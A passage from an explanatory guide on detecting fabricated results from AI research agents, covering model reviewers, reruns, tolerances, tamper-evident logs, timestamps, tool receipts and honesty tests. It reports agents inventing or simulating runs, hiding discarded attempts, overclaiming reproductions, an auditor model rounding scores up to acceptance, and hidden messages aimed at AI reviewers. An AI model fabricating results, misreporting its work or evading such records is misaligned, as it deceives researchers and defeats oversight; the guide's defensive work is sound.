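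At that threshold, the reviewers accepted 67.0% of the fabricated papers that claimed extraordinary improvements, 53.5% of those with elaborate but invented statistics, and 32.0% of those that relied on flattering comparisons. At a slightly lower threshold, they accepted 82.0% of the papers that claimed extraordinary improvements. The fabricated papers therefore did at least as well as real submissions, and some kinds did much better.

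The reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and recommended the paper anyway. Of the three, o3 flagged integrity concerns most often, in 26–51% of papers depending on the type of fabrication. Between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged still got a score high enough for acceptance. For o4-mini the range was 50–100%, but it flagged fewer than 9% of papers, so those percentages are based on few cases.

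Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve this. When the developers added an integrity check to the review and tested it on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%. These acceptance rates combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the additional accepted papers may be real. In detecting fabrication, o3 was right 67% of the time but wrongly flagged 45% of the real papers. The other two models were right no more than half the time.

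All these reviewers date from 2025, but a newer test found a similar gap between comments and scores. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the traditional paper with a structured package of research materials, and uses a language model to audit these packages. The auditor flagged a planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the relevant score as far as the marking rules required. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded the overall mean up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. The paper proposes that the model list its findings and ordinary software calculate the verdict from them.

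### What access an auditor needs

A human or model auditor can detect a fault only if it changes the materials they examine. The table shows the minimum materials needed to detect each kind of fault, with an example that could occur in the comparison of recipes A and B.

| Fault | What the auditor needs | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Misattributed number | Result files with clear labels | The mean for recipe B is really one seed's accuracy |
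| Simulated component | The code that produced the result | The script sets recipe A's accuracy to 0.85 |
| Undisclosed selection | Logs of every attempt, including discarded ones | The agent tried 20 versions and reported the best |
| Run that never took place | The harness's execution record | No command started recipe B's fifth run |

The saved outputs should be as detailed as possible. *RECLAIM* (2026) describes a model auditor that treats the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims. If the logs are not enough to check a claim, the auditor writes its own scripts and recalculates the result from the saved outputs. In the example, it would need all 1,500 answers from the ten trained models, because it could not recalculate the ten accuracies from the accuracies alone. The auditor's verdicts on 396 runs agreed fairly well with those of human graders, with an F1 score (which combines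 precision and recall) of 0.82 out of 1. Recalculation can expose a wrong formula, but it would reproduce the reported accuracy if the agent had invented the answers too.

The auditor should not be able to change the evidence. In the audit tests in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), each auditor works in a fresh, read-only environment without network access. It labels every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counts as detecting an error. A recipient can ask for the same labels, with the file and line behind each, so that a person can check the serious findings without repeating the whole audit.

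A model auditor also reads text written by the agent under investigation. Luo and colleagues point out that some human authors have hidden messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, and that research agents could do the same. Code comments and log lines could also contain such messages. The recipient should therefore give the auditor its instructions separately from the package and tell it to treat all of the package's contents as evidence.

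## Running the experiment again

Running the experiment again produces new evidence, whereas the earlier checks examine existing material. It also takes more work and often fails for reasons unrelated to fabrication, so it makes sense to read the code first. The checking agent in *FABSCORE* ran code only for claims it could not settle by reading.

A recipient can repeat the comparison of recipes A and B in three ways:

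| What the recipient runs | What agreement shows | What can cause disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The same code, data and seeds on another machine | The code in the package produces the reported numbers | Missing files, different software, or numbers that came from somewhere else |
| The same code with new seeds or fresh data | The code gives a similar result without the original random numbers or test items | Ordinary variation, or an original result chosen because it was lucky |
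| New code written from the described method | The result does not depend on the original code | An incomplete description, or a mistake in either version of the code |

Authors use different names for these. *REPRO-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on social-science papers, calls a result reproducible if the same data and methods give consistent results, and replicable if the methods hold up on new data. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, replication means writing the code again. That benchmark removes some functions from a working codebase for an agent to rewrite, a task between rerunning code and writing all of it from scratch. A recipient can similarly rewrite only the function that calculates the accuracy, which takes far less work than rewriting the training code.

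Whoever writes the new code should not know the expected answer, because they might keep adjusting the code until it produces 0.850. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) enforce this in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, where agents repeat social-science studies. The agents work from the original data and a description of the methods, without seeing the original code, results or paper.

A new implementation tests whether the claim is true, not whether the original run took place. If recipe A is better, a careful reimplementation could confirm a result that a model had made up.

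### Simulated results reproduce too

The simulated `evaluate.py` returns the same ten accuracies whenever somebody reruns it. With seeds 6 to 10, it returns new accuracies that are still centred on 0.85 and 0.81. With fresh test items, the accuracies don't change. The script therefore passes the first two kinds of rerun and fails only the third, which takes the most work. The quantum error-correction program that returned a stored answer would also give the same output every time.

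A real experiment can be reproducible and still not support its conclusion. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the first drafts of five AI-written studies and reproduced the reported numbers in all of them. For one study, the regenerated paper matched the original byte for byte. That study credited an improvement to embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a model's input. But when the agent shuffled the embeddings or changed the random seed, the result changed by as much as it had with the real embeddings. The agent had written a rule in advance for qualifying such a result, but it left the qualification out of its abstract.

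Another of the five studies took both the labels it was auditing and the correct answers from one database. Rerunning the code could not have revealed the problem, because every rerun would use the same database.

### Changing the input

A recipient can expose a simulated component by changing something that the result should depend on. Suppose the 150 test items are multiple-choice questions with four options, and each letter is correct about equally often. The recipient shuffles the answer key so that each question is scored against another question's answer. A trained model should then score about 0.25, and only about one shuffle in 20 should give a score below 0.18 or above 0.32.

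Other changes also have predictable results:

| Change | Accuracy from a real evaluation |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the answer key | About 0.25 for both recipes |
| Replace the trained models with untrained ones | About 0.25 |
| Load recipe B's models under the name "A" | About 0.813 for "A" |
| Supply prepared answers, of which 120 are right | Exactly 0.800 |

The simulated `evaluate.py` would return its original accuracies in every case. The prepared answers can also expose subtler tampering, such as a script that measures the accuracy properly and then adds 0.05 for recipe A. That script would return 0.850 instead of 0.800. These changes take minutes because none of them requires new training.

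The recipient can also test the training code by training ten models with recipe B and labeling five of them "A". The two groups should have nearly the same average accuracy. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.015, as reported for recipe B, the gap between the averages should be less than about 0.022 in 95% of such tests. A gap near 0.037 would suggest that something other than the recipe is causing the difference.

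The wrong answers that Luo and colleagues planted in their test data work on the same principle.

A real evaluation can also produce the same score before and after the shuffle. If the right answer to 85% of the items is "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 0.85 both times, although this score is not evidence that the model learned anything. The recipient can distinguish this case from a simulated component by looking at the individual answers or reading the code.

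### Setting up a clean rerun

A rerun on the original agent's machine may pick up old results or edited files without anyone noticing. The recipient can avoid this by following these steps:

1. Use a new machine or container (an isolated software environment) that the original agent cannot access.
2. Move the old results, cached files and saved models out of the folder, so that the code cannot read them instead of computing new ones.
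3. Install the exact library versions from the original run. If the package does not list them, ask the sender.
4. Download the data from its original publisher, and compare its hash with that of the copy in the package.
5. Write down the claim, the metric, the test set and the tolerance before starting. The tolerance is how far the new result may differ from the reported one and still count as agreement.
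6. Start the whole experiment from one script and save all its output.
7. Record every change needed to make the code work, and check that none of them alters the calculation under test.

An agent asked to rerun an experiment may copy old results instead. *RECLAIM* gave agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and in nine of 400 attempts the main failure was repeating a number included with the authors' files. The benchmark scores such an attempt zero, even if the number is right.

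Some benchmarks build the other steps into their rules. *PaperBench*, an OpenAI test in which agents replicate papers without seeing the authors' code, requires a `reproduce.sh` script and checks whether it reproduces the reported results. The workflow by Hans and Bilionis makes each selected claim in a paper a separate target. *RECLAIM* also specifies the exact experiment in advance. For one paper on adapting image-recognition models, the agent had to obtain 79.42% accuracy, within a stated tolerance, on a named set of satellite images.

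### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can matter. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next or between two models of GPU. Each training step starts from the parameters that the last one produced, so a tiny difference can grow over thousands of steps. Some software has a setting that forces a fixed order, which usually makes it slower, but even then results may differ on different hardware.

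Exact agreement can therefore be a warning sign. If a long GPU training run on a different machine reproduces the original error rate to 16 digits, the recipient should check whether the code actually trained anything. An accuracy measured on 150 items is much coarser, so it can easily match by chance.

Library updates can cause larger differences. Version 0.22 of the Python library scikit-learn raised the default number of decision trees in a random forest from 10 to 100. An unchanged script that relied on the default would fit a different model after the update.

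The seed is often the largest source of variation between runs. The example report gives a standard deviation of 0.012 across recipe A's five seeds, so genuine runs of the same code with different seeds will often differ by one or two percentage points.

### Setting a tolerance from the spread across seeds

Suppose the original report used n seeds and the recipient plans to run m new ones. If the accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the new mean should fall within this distance of the reported mean in 95% of honest reruns:

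tolerance = t × SD × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here SD is the reported standard deviation. The multiplier t depends on the number of original seeds and is 2.78 for five.

With one new run of recipe A, the tolerance is 2.78 × 0.012 × √(1/5 + 1), or about 0.036, so any accuracy from 0.814 to 0.886 would agree with the report. This tolerance is almost as large as the claimed gap of 0.037 between the recipes, so a single run is weak evidence of which recipe is better. With five new runs, the tolerance falls to 0.021, and the new mean should be between 0.829 and 0.871.

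The claim is about the difference between the recipes, so the recipient should set a tolerance for that too. The standard error of the reported difference is 0.00859, and a rerun with five new seeds per recipe has about the same error. Together they give a standard error of 0.00859 × √2, or about 0.0121. With 8 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.31, which gives a tolerance of 0.028. The new difference should lie between 0.009 and 0.065. A difference of zero or below would be inconsistent with the report.

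This method relies on the reported standard deviation, which the model may also have invented. If the invented value is too large, almost any result will pass, and if it is too small, genuine results will fail. The recipient can estimate the standard deviation independently by running several seeds per recipe. Even a correct 95% tolerance rejects one genuine result in 20, so false alarms add up over many claims here too.

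### Choosing what to rerun

Few recipients can rerun everything. They should start with the headline claims, because a false one would undermine the whole report, and then pick others at random. The random picks matter because in Miyai and colleagues' system, the invented experiments were mostly ablations and secondary analyses. Recipients should choose what to rerun after receiving the package, without help from the agent that produced it.

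If a share f of the claims is fabricated and the recipient checks n at random, the probability of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Claims checked | f = 0.20 | f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |
| 59 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The formula assumes that a check always exposes a fabricated claim. If it does so only half the time, ten checks at f = 0.20 have a 65% chance of exposing at least one. Even ten clean checks are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of the claims being false.

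Fabricated claims often cluster, because one simulated script can produce a whole table of results. Suppose a package has 100 claims from 20 scripts, five from each, and four of the scripts are simulated. Checking all ten claims from two randomly chosen scripts gives the recipient a 37% chance of including a simulated script, while checking one claim from each of ten randomly chosen scripts gives a 96% chance. The recipient should therefore spread the checks over as many scripts as possible.

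Rerunning a smaller version of an experiment can save a lot of money. *RECLAIM* picks the cheapest configuration in each paper that still supports the central claim. The paper already reports a result for that configuration, so the new result can be compared with it. Shrinking an experiment below anything in the paper is riskier, since a good method can perform worse than the alternatives at small scale.

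Retraining all ten models in the example would take about 7 to 11 hours on an H100 at the realistic speeds estimated earlier. At *RECLAIM*'s price of $2 per H100-hour, this would cost $14 to $22, so there is little reason not to retrain them.

### How often published work fails to reproduce

Failure rates for ordinary published research give a baseline for judging a failed rerun. In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. These were about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. SAI's system downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper. It completed 105 reproductions.

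The system reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. 机器之心 gives these figures out of all 105 reproductions. The science writer 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, and Qazinform, in *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, give them out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, which makes the shares 37% and 9%. 程 also calls the other 58 papers impossible to reproduce, which is an overstatement because the system could have confirmed up to 40% of the claims in any of them.

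The median paper had 28–30% of its claims reproduced. That figure includes experiments that SAI's system never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Without them, the median rises to 42–50%, so a large part of the shortfall came from the limits of the audit. Code that would not run, missing files and broken software dependencies also caused failures. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can now repeat those experiments exactly.

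SAI also found discrepancies that a missing file would not explain. One paper's main selling point was training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another had a table of reliability scores from a judge model. The released code included neither that model nor any script to calculate the scores.

Money is another obstacle. SAI estimated the median cost of a complete rerun at about $8,900, with 17 of the 105 papers above $100,000 and the most expensive close to $2.2 million.

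Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger and cheaper exercise that summer, a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 accepted papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every tested claim in 266, or 12%. In 23%, at least one claim was contradicted or disputed. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed attempt can be due to the team rather than the paper.

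The organiser, the AI company Hugging Face, offered the first 750 applicants $20 each in computing credit, according to its *Reproducing ICML 2026*. That would buy about ten H100-hours at *RECLAIM*'s price. Abid mentions tests of limited scale.

Many of the obstacles are visible without running anything. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen papers. Only 87 had released code, and only eight had code that the auditing agent could find for every result it traced. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the agent's findings and judged 1.7% incorrect. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) used problems reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to build a test of how well agents audit reproducibility. This avoids much of the manual work that earlier tests required. Before paying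 for a rerun, a recipient can ask the sender to fill any gaps that an agent finds when auditing the code.

### Agents as reproducers

A recipient may want to have another agent do the rerun. *RECLAIM* tested four agents on its 100 papers and gave each agent one attempt per paper. The table shows the best result for each level of access.

| What the authors had released | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
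|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code, but public data | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The agents rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. The benchmark left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their cost, so stronger agents might do better.

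In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) report similar difficulty outside machine learning. They gave ten combinations of language model and harness 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best earned 59.08% of the available partial credit but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks. For 71 of the tasks, no combination achieved a full reproduction. The agents could often build a plausible model and run the simulation, but they were weakest at validating the result.

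An agent's own verdict on a rerun needs checking as much as the original report did. In *RECLAIM*, the agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. The recipient should keep the rerun's execution record and check for themselves whether the numbers fall within the tolerance.

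### What a failed rerun proves

*RECLAIM* also shows that an agent's failure to reproduce a result is only weak evidence of fabrication. The best agent failed on 59% of the 34 papers that had code, data and trained models. If all those papers were honest, and the agent failed on every fabricated result, a failure would be only 1.7 times (1 ÷ 0.59) as likely for a fabricated result as for an honest one. A recipient who thought fabrication was 10% likely before the failure should raise that to about 16%. When the agent has to write the code itself, the ratio is about 1.2, and the probability rises only to 12%.

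A crash during installation provides almost no evidence about the result. A failure is more informative when the agent follows the method faithfully but its result falls outside the tolerance, as happened in 76 of the 400 attempts. However, nobody had repeated those experiments by hand on the same computers, so the benchmark's developers could not separate the agents' mistakes from variation between seeds and machines.

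If the rerun matches the reported accuracy for recipe B but falls well below it for recipe A, a general fault in the setup is less likely, since both recipes use the same data and test. The recipient can then ask for the original recipe A models and evaluate them on the clean machine. If they score about 0.850, the evaluation was sound and the discrepancy arose in training, perhaps from a setting the report left out. If they score much lower, the reported accuracy did not come from those models on that test. The sender may have supplied the wrong files, so the recipient should compare their hashes with any recorded during the original run before concluding that somebody made up the number.

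## Setting up an experiment so that a missing run shows

Most of the checks so far depend on whatever evidence survived the experiment. Someone giving an agent a new experiment can arrange for better evidence in advance, so that a run that never took place leaves a visible gap in the record.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's hands

An agent must not be able to write or change the record used to check its work. Its own log breaks this rule, however detailed it is. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* recommends logging everything and has its agent write a session log of the tasks it finished and the files it created. The log helps with long projects, but the agent can invent a run there as easily as in the report. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* keeps fuller records, including the request, response and cost of every API call, but they have the same weakness because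 the agent maintains them itself.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that comes closer to the rule. For every tool call, the application around the model logs the tool, its inputs, the time and the hashes of the files it read or wrote. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. But the log is a plain-text file in the project folder, and the agent runs commands with the user's permissions, so an ordinary command could presumably change it. The application also doesn't hash files above 512 MB, so it would not hash the saved models in the example, which are about 2 GB each.

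A researcher can rely on a log that the agent could not change, but a journal has to consider that the researcher could have edited it. Keita and Homan (2026) therefore argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that an independent service should sign the record. A digital signature is a code computed from a document with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the document has not changed since it was signed. Whoever holds the private key can sign a false record, so the researcher must not hold it.

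### A minimal design

A small set-up needs five parts:

1. The harness runs under a different user account from the agent's commands. It sends its log to storage that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones.
2. Before the experiment, the harness receives a list of the planned runs. It logs each run once before the command starts and again when the command ends, with the exit status.
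3. When a command ends, the harness copies the output files to the same storage and logs their hashes.
4. A fixed script calculates the means, standard deviations and significance test from the stored files.
5. The report contains placeholders such as `{{recipe_B.mean}}`, and the script fills them in.

In the earlier example, recipe B's fourth run crashed and nobody started its fifth. This design would show an exit status of 1 for the fourth and no entry for the fifth, and the script could leave recipe B's mean blank until somebody had completed both.

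The placeholders guard against misattributed numbers. Lee and colleagues told their agents in advance that every number had to trace to a log entry, yet most submissions failed the integrity check. A script that fills in the placeholders does not depend on the agent following that instruction. A placeholder can still point to the wrong result, but a reader can see which result it refers to.

A gap in the log is evidence of a missing run only if the log does not lose entries. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recording system that never delays the agent, so it may drop entries when its local storage is full. In tests on ten scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and tool call but only about 65% of all the evidence the scenarios were supposed to produce. When recording agents, Keita and Homan's K-Veritas instead commits an entry before each designated action can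 take effect. An experiment may then have to wait if the log is unavailable, but a missing entry is stronger evidence that the action never happened.

Neither approach covers steps taken outside the instrumented harness, which leave no trace in its records, as *Autonomous Research Agents* points out. The harness should therefore hold the only passwords for the computing cluster and the data, so that the agent cannot start a run any other way.

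### Chaining the log entries

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Each entry gets a link, which is a hash of the entry together with the previous link:

link = SHA-256(entry + previous link)

As a toy example, suppose each link is the remainder when 5 × previous link + entry is divided by 97, and the chain starts from 10. Three models answer 127, 129 and 122 items correctly, which gives the links 80, 44 and 51. If someone later changes 127 to 130, all three links change, to 83, 59 and 29. A forger could easily find other entries that lead back to 51 with this formula, but doing the same with SHA-256 is infeasible.

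Someone who controls the whole log can still defeat the chain by rewriting an entry and recalculating every later link, or by cutting off the last few entries, which leaves a valid shorter chain. The harness therefore has to send the latest link to a place that neither the agent nor the researcher controls. That 64-character value commits them to every entry so far. In K-Veritas, an independent server signs the opening entry and the final link, and the verification program reports the first entry that does not fit the chain.

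### Proving that a file existed by a certain time

A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed before a given time. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the sender submits only the file's hash to a timestamp authority, so the authority never sees the contents. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. Anyone with the file can later hash it and check the signature.

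A dishonest timestamping authority could backdate a signature. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking each timestamp to earlier ones in a chain, so that the authority could not insert an old date without disturbing the later entries. Public transparency logs use a related structure, a tree of hashes. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes can prove that a particular entry is present. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people. Seyedkazemi Ardebili adopts a remedy from earlier work, in which independent witnesses also sign each version before anyone relies on it.

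A timestamp does not show who made the file, how long before the timestamp they made it or whether the contents are true. It also does not show what else the sender timestamped, so someone could timestamp 20 different predictions and later reveal only the correct one. A public register with one plan per project makes this harder.

### Proving that a file was made after a certain time

Showing that a file is no older than a given time requires including information in it that nobody could have known earlier. A public randomness beacon supplies this by publishing a new, unpredictable value at regular intervals and archiving the old ones. NIST has operated a beacon that publishes a signed 512-bit value every minute. In the drand network, several organisations produce each value jointly, so no single one can predict it.

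Copying the beacon value into a results file shows only that somebody edited the file after the value came out. The results could be a year old. The value has to enter the computation, which is easy to arrange by using it to set the seeds:

seed for run A1 = first 8 characters of SHA-256(beacon value + "A1")

If the training code uses that seed to set the starting parameters and the data order, nobody can have begun that exact run before the beacon published its value.

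### A timeline that encloses a run

Suppose the researcher repeats the comparison of recipes A and B on one H100, and each training run takes 50 minutes. A plan file lists the ten runs, the rule for setting the seeds, the two beacon values to use, the metric and the significance test. It also has the hashes of the code and of a pool of 1,000 possible test items.

| Time (UTC) | Event | What it establishes |
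|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | An authority timestamps the plan | The plan existed before training |
| 09:00 | The beacon publishes the first value | Nobody knew the seeds before this |
| 09:01–17:21 | The harness executes ten training runs | |
| 17:25 | An authority timestamps the hashes of the ten models | The models existed by this time |
| 17:30 | The beacon publishes the second value, which selects 150 test items | Nobody knew the test items before this |
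| 17:31–17:41 | The harness tests the models | |
| 17:45 | An authority timestamps the log's last link | The results existed by this time |

Training with these seeds must fit in the 505 minutes between 09:00 and 17:25. Each run takes at least 20 minutes, as calculated earlier, so one H100 could complete at most 25 runs in that time. The agent also cannot keep trying seeds until one gives a good result, because the plan fixed the rule for choosing them. The second beacon value prevents the agent from training specifically on the 150 test items, though it could still train on the whole pool.

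The timeline shows when files appeared, but a model could invent ten accuracies between 17:31 and 17:41 and produce the same final timestamp. The recipient can check for this by replaying the order of the training data from a seed, then repeating one run of their choice. They can also evaluate the saved models, whose hashes the agent could not change after 17:25.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

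A receipt is a signed record of one tool call. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that executes the call creates the receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, the number of results and some facts extracted from the output. The software signs it with an HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it cannot make a valid receipt for a call that did not happen.

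Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed agent replies, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of the references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of the wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free replies and took about 12 milliseconds per reply. Because the errors were planted, the rates may differ for errors that agents make on their own.

Two details of the design limit its use as evidence. First, in the published format, the signature covers the identifier, tool name, two hashes and time, but not the number of results. This contradicts Basu's statement that changing that number would invalidate the signature. A checker can instead recount the results from the stored output, because the signature covers that output's hash. Second, an HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt can forge one. That may be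 acceptable inside one laboratory, but a journal would need signatures it can check with a public key.

A valid receipt can also be attached to the wrong claim. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) guard against this without an extra signature by computing one hash that covers the exact claim, the supporting passage, the source version and the sequence of events that led to the answer. When they swapped claims, evidence and runs between valid records, their system detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. For claim swaps, a citation with a separate log detected 18%, while the combined record detected 99%. Creating and checking a record took about 2 milliseconds.

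Those tests used answers to questions about documents. For an experiment, the equivalent record would link the figure 0.813 in the report to recipe B's mean in a specific results file. The record would not show that the passage or file supports the claim. Hu and colleagues also planted 16 claims designed to fool a simple test of shared words, and the test accepted all of them.

For experiments that query a commercial model, the company that answers the requests could sign the receipts, so the record would not depend on the honesty of the agent or its operator. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes such a design.

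### Provenance formats and supply-chain records

W3C PROV is a standard vocabulary for describing where something came from. It distinguishes entities, such as files, from the activities that used or generated them and the people or programs responsible. A PROV record could list an evaluation, the ten model files it used, the `results.json` it generated, and the figure 0.850 as derived from that file. Different tools can read the same record, but PROV includes no signature or check that its contents are true.

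Software developers use signed records to detect tampering between writing a program and releasing it. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a list of the permitted steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. In the example, a verifier could check that the models from the training step are the ones supplied to the evaluation step. SLSA defines security levels for building software. At the higher levels, the build service, rather than the developer's own script, must create and sign the record.

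Keita and Homan object that these systems link a released program to the process that built it, but not a numerical result to the computation behind it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili adds that a fixed series of steps is a poor match for an agent that decides what to do as it goes. Both objections matter less for an experiment with fixed training, evaluation and reporting steps, because a signed step can produce its results file. A more serious gap is that the hashes show which files were available to a script but not whether it used them, so the simulated `evaluate.py` could receive ten genuine models without opening any of them.

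### Attested hardware and proofs of computation

Software that records a run gets its information from the operating system, and someone with full control of the machine can make the operating system return false readings. Attested hardware reduces this risk. Some processors can run a program in protected memory, hash the software they loaded and sign the hash with a key built into the chip. The recipient supplies a fresh random value for the processor to include in what it signs, so the sender cannot reuse an old signature.

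The signature shows that a genuine processor loaded that exact software. The recipient has to trust the manufacturer and the protection around the key, but researchers have extracted such keys from processors more than once. For a training run, the GPU needs the same protection as the main processor. Keita and Homan plan to add hardware attestation to K-Veritas, which so far relies on software.

A cryptographic proof of computation shows that a stated program, given certain inputs, produced a certain output. Whoever runs the program also generates the proof. Someone else can then check it with much less work than repeating the computation, and without any special trust in the machine that ran it. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps private inputs, such as a model's parameters, hidden.

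These proofs are still slow to produce for language models. Basu, drawing on earlier work, says one system takes minutes of proving time per query and describes another as thousands of times slower than ordinary use of the model. At two minutes per answer, proofs for the 1,500 answers in the example would take 50 hours. Those figures do not cover training. If proving made training 1,000 times slower, the ten runs would take about 10 to 15 months on one H100, at the realistic speeds estimated earlier. Repeating the whole experiment would be much faster.

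### A signed simulation is still a simulation

K-Veritas combines several of these instruments. A researcher puts `kveritas run --seal --` in front of the usual command. The program records the output, hashes the code and monitors the processor, memory and GPU. It then sends a single hash of the whole session to a server, which signs it without seeing the data. The server also counts every run recorded by the program, including failures, so a researcher cannot present the best of 20 recorded runs as the only one, though runs made without the program remain hidden.

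One public record shows a single training run of a small language model with 15 million parameters. The run is listed as lasting 2 hours and 23 minutes, with GPU use reaching 99%. The record contains 7,200 hardware readings, but at one per second, the rate in the system's description, there would be about 8,580. The discrepancy does not undermine the signature, but a recipient who relies on the readings should ask what caused it.

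If someone ran the simulated `evaluate.py` under K-Veritas, the signature would be valid and the record would correctly show that this code printed these accuracies at this time, but the accuracies would still come from a simulated component. A timestamp, a tool receipt, a hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof would have the same limitation, because the script did execute and produce those numbers.

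The hardware readings might raise suspicion, because the script mostly waits, but a genuine evaluation can look similar. Another public K-Veritas record covers a 1.8-second calculation with no GPU use, and the system reports too few readings to judge it. The sealed copy of the code is more useful because the sender cannot later replace the script with a better one, so a reader can trace the accuracies back through the version that ran.

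### Testing how the agent behaves

A random token can show that the agent executed something. For each run, the harness creates a new token of 32 hexadecimal characters and stores it outside the model's conversation, where the program can read it. The program has to print the token with its results. A model that writes the output without executing anything would have to guess the token, with about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. In the example, ten runs would need ten different tokens.

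An agent that can read files might look up the token, or add a line that prints it to a simulated script. A somewhat better version gives each test item its own token and requires a hash of all the tokens and answers, in order. A script that never opens the test file cannot produce the correct hash. An agent could still write code that reads the tokens and invents the answers, so this test detects emulated runs much more reliably than it detects simulated components.

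A researcher can also test the agent with a task it cannot complete. The researcher asks for the usual comparison of recipes A and B but removes the 150 test items and every copy the agent could reach. The agent passes if it reports that the file is missing and gives no accuracy. It may use mock data to check its code if it clearly labels the output, but it fails if it presents any accuracy as the result. The researcher should read the code and files as well as the report, because a fallback to mock data may be missing from the report.

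The test needs a control in which the file is present, since an agent that always gives up would otherwise pass. The researcher can vary the fault by supplying an empty file or by denying access to the real one. If the agent behaves properly in all of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

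*Outcome Monitors* (2026) studies tool failures in general, but its instructions to the agent suit such a test. The agent must not replace a tool's result with its own knowledge, and if no available approach can complete a required step, it must stop and report which step failed and why. When the system detects a faulty result, it also attaches a note comparing the expected and observed results. A harness could similarly report that it expected 150 items and found none. The researcher should run the test with and without these aids, because instructions not to invent results have failed before.

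### Proposals for published research

Several recent proposals would make records like these part of a publication. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the code and the logs of the entire process for research by AI systems. According to NDTV, Shah's team wants the logs to show what a system tried, what failed and what it reported. Such logs would help reveal when a system had selected which results to report without disclosing it.

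*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that each record show not only the tool calls but also which earlier files a result came from, what evidence supports each claim and who or what accepted it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind as a design specification whose checker nobody had yet built or tested. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on experiments in which a scientist supervised several agents. The team kept complete logs of the exchanges between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents, so a reader can see who was responsible for each decision.

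Keita and Homan propose that computer science conferences introduce signed records in three phases. Authors would first submit them voluntarily in return for a badge. Conferences would then expect them, and eventually could reject a paper before review if it lacked one. Keita and Homan estimate that this would take 3 to 8 years.

Badges alone may not change much. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 security papers in which committees that checked code and data had not significantly improved their availability or whether they worked. Under a strict requirement, companies may not want to reveal their hardware, so the proposal would let them submit a shorter record without those details. But then nobody could compare the claimed training with the GPU's activity, which is one of the few ways to notice a superficial fake. The proposal also gives considerable power to whoever operates the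 signing service, so it calls for several independent services whose verdicts are treated as advice.

### What it costs

The right amount of protection depends on whom the record has to convince. The set-up times in the table are rough estimates.

| | Single user | Laboratory | Journal or conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to set up | A separate account for the harness, a log and free timestamps | A shared log server, a template for reports and someone to manage keys | An independent signing service, automatic checks at submission and a way to appeal |
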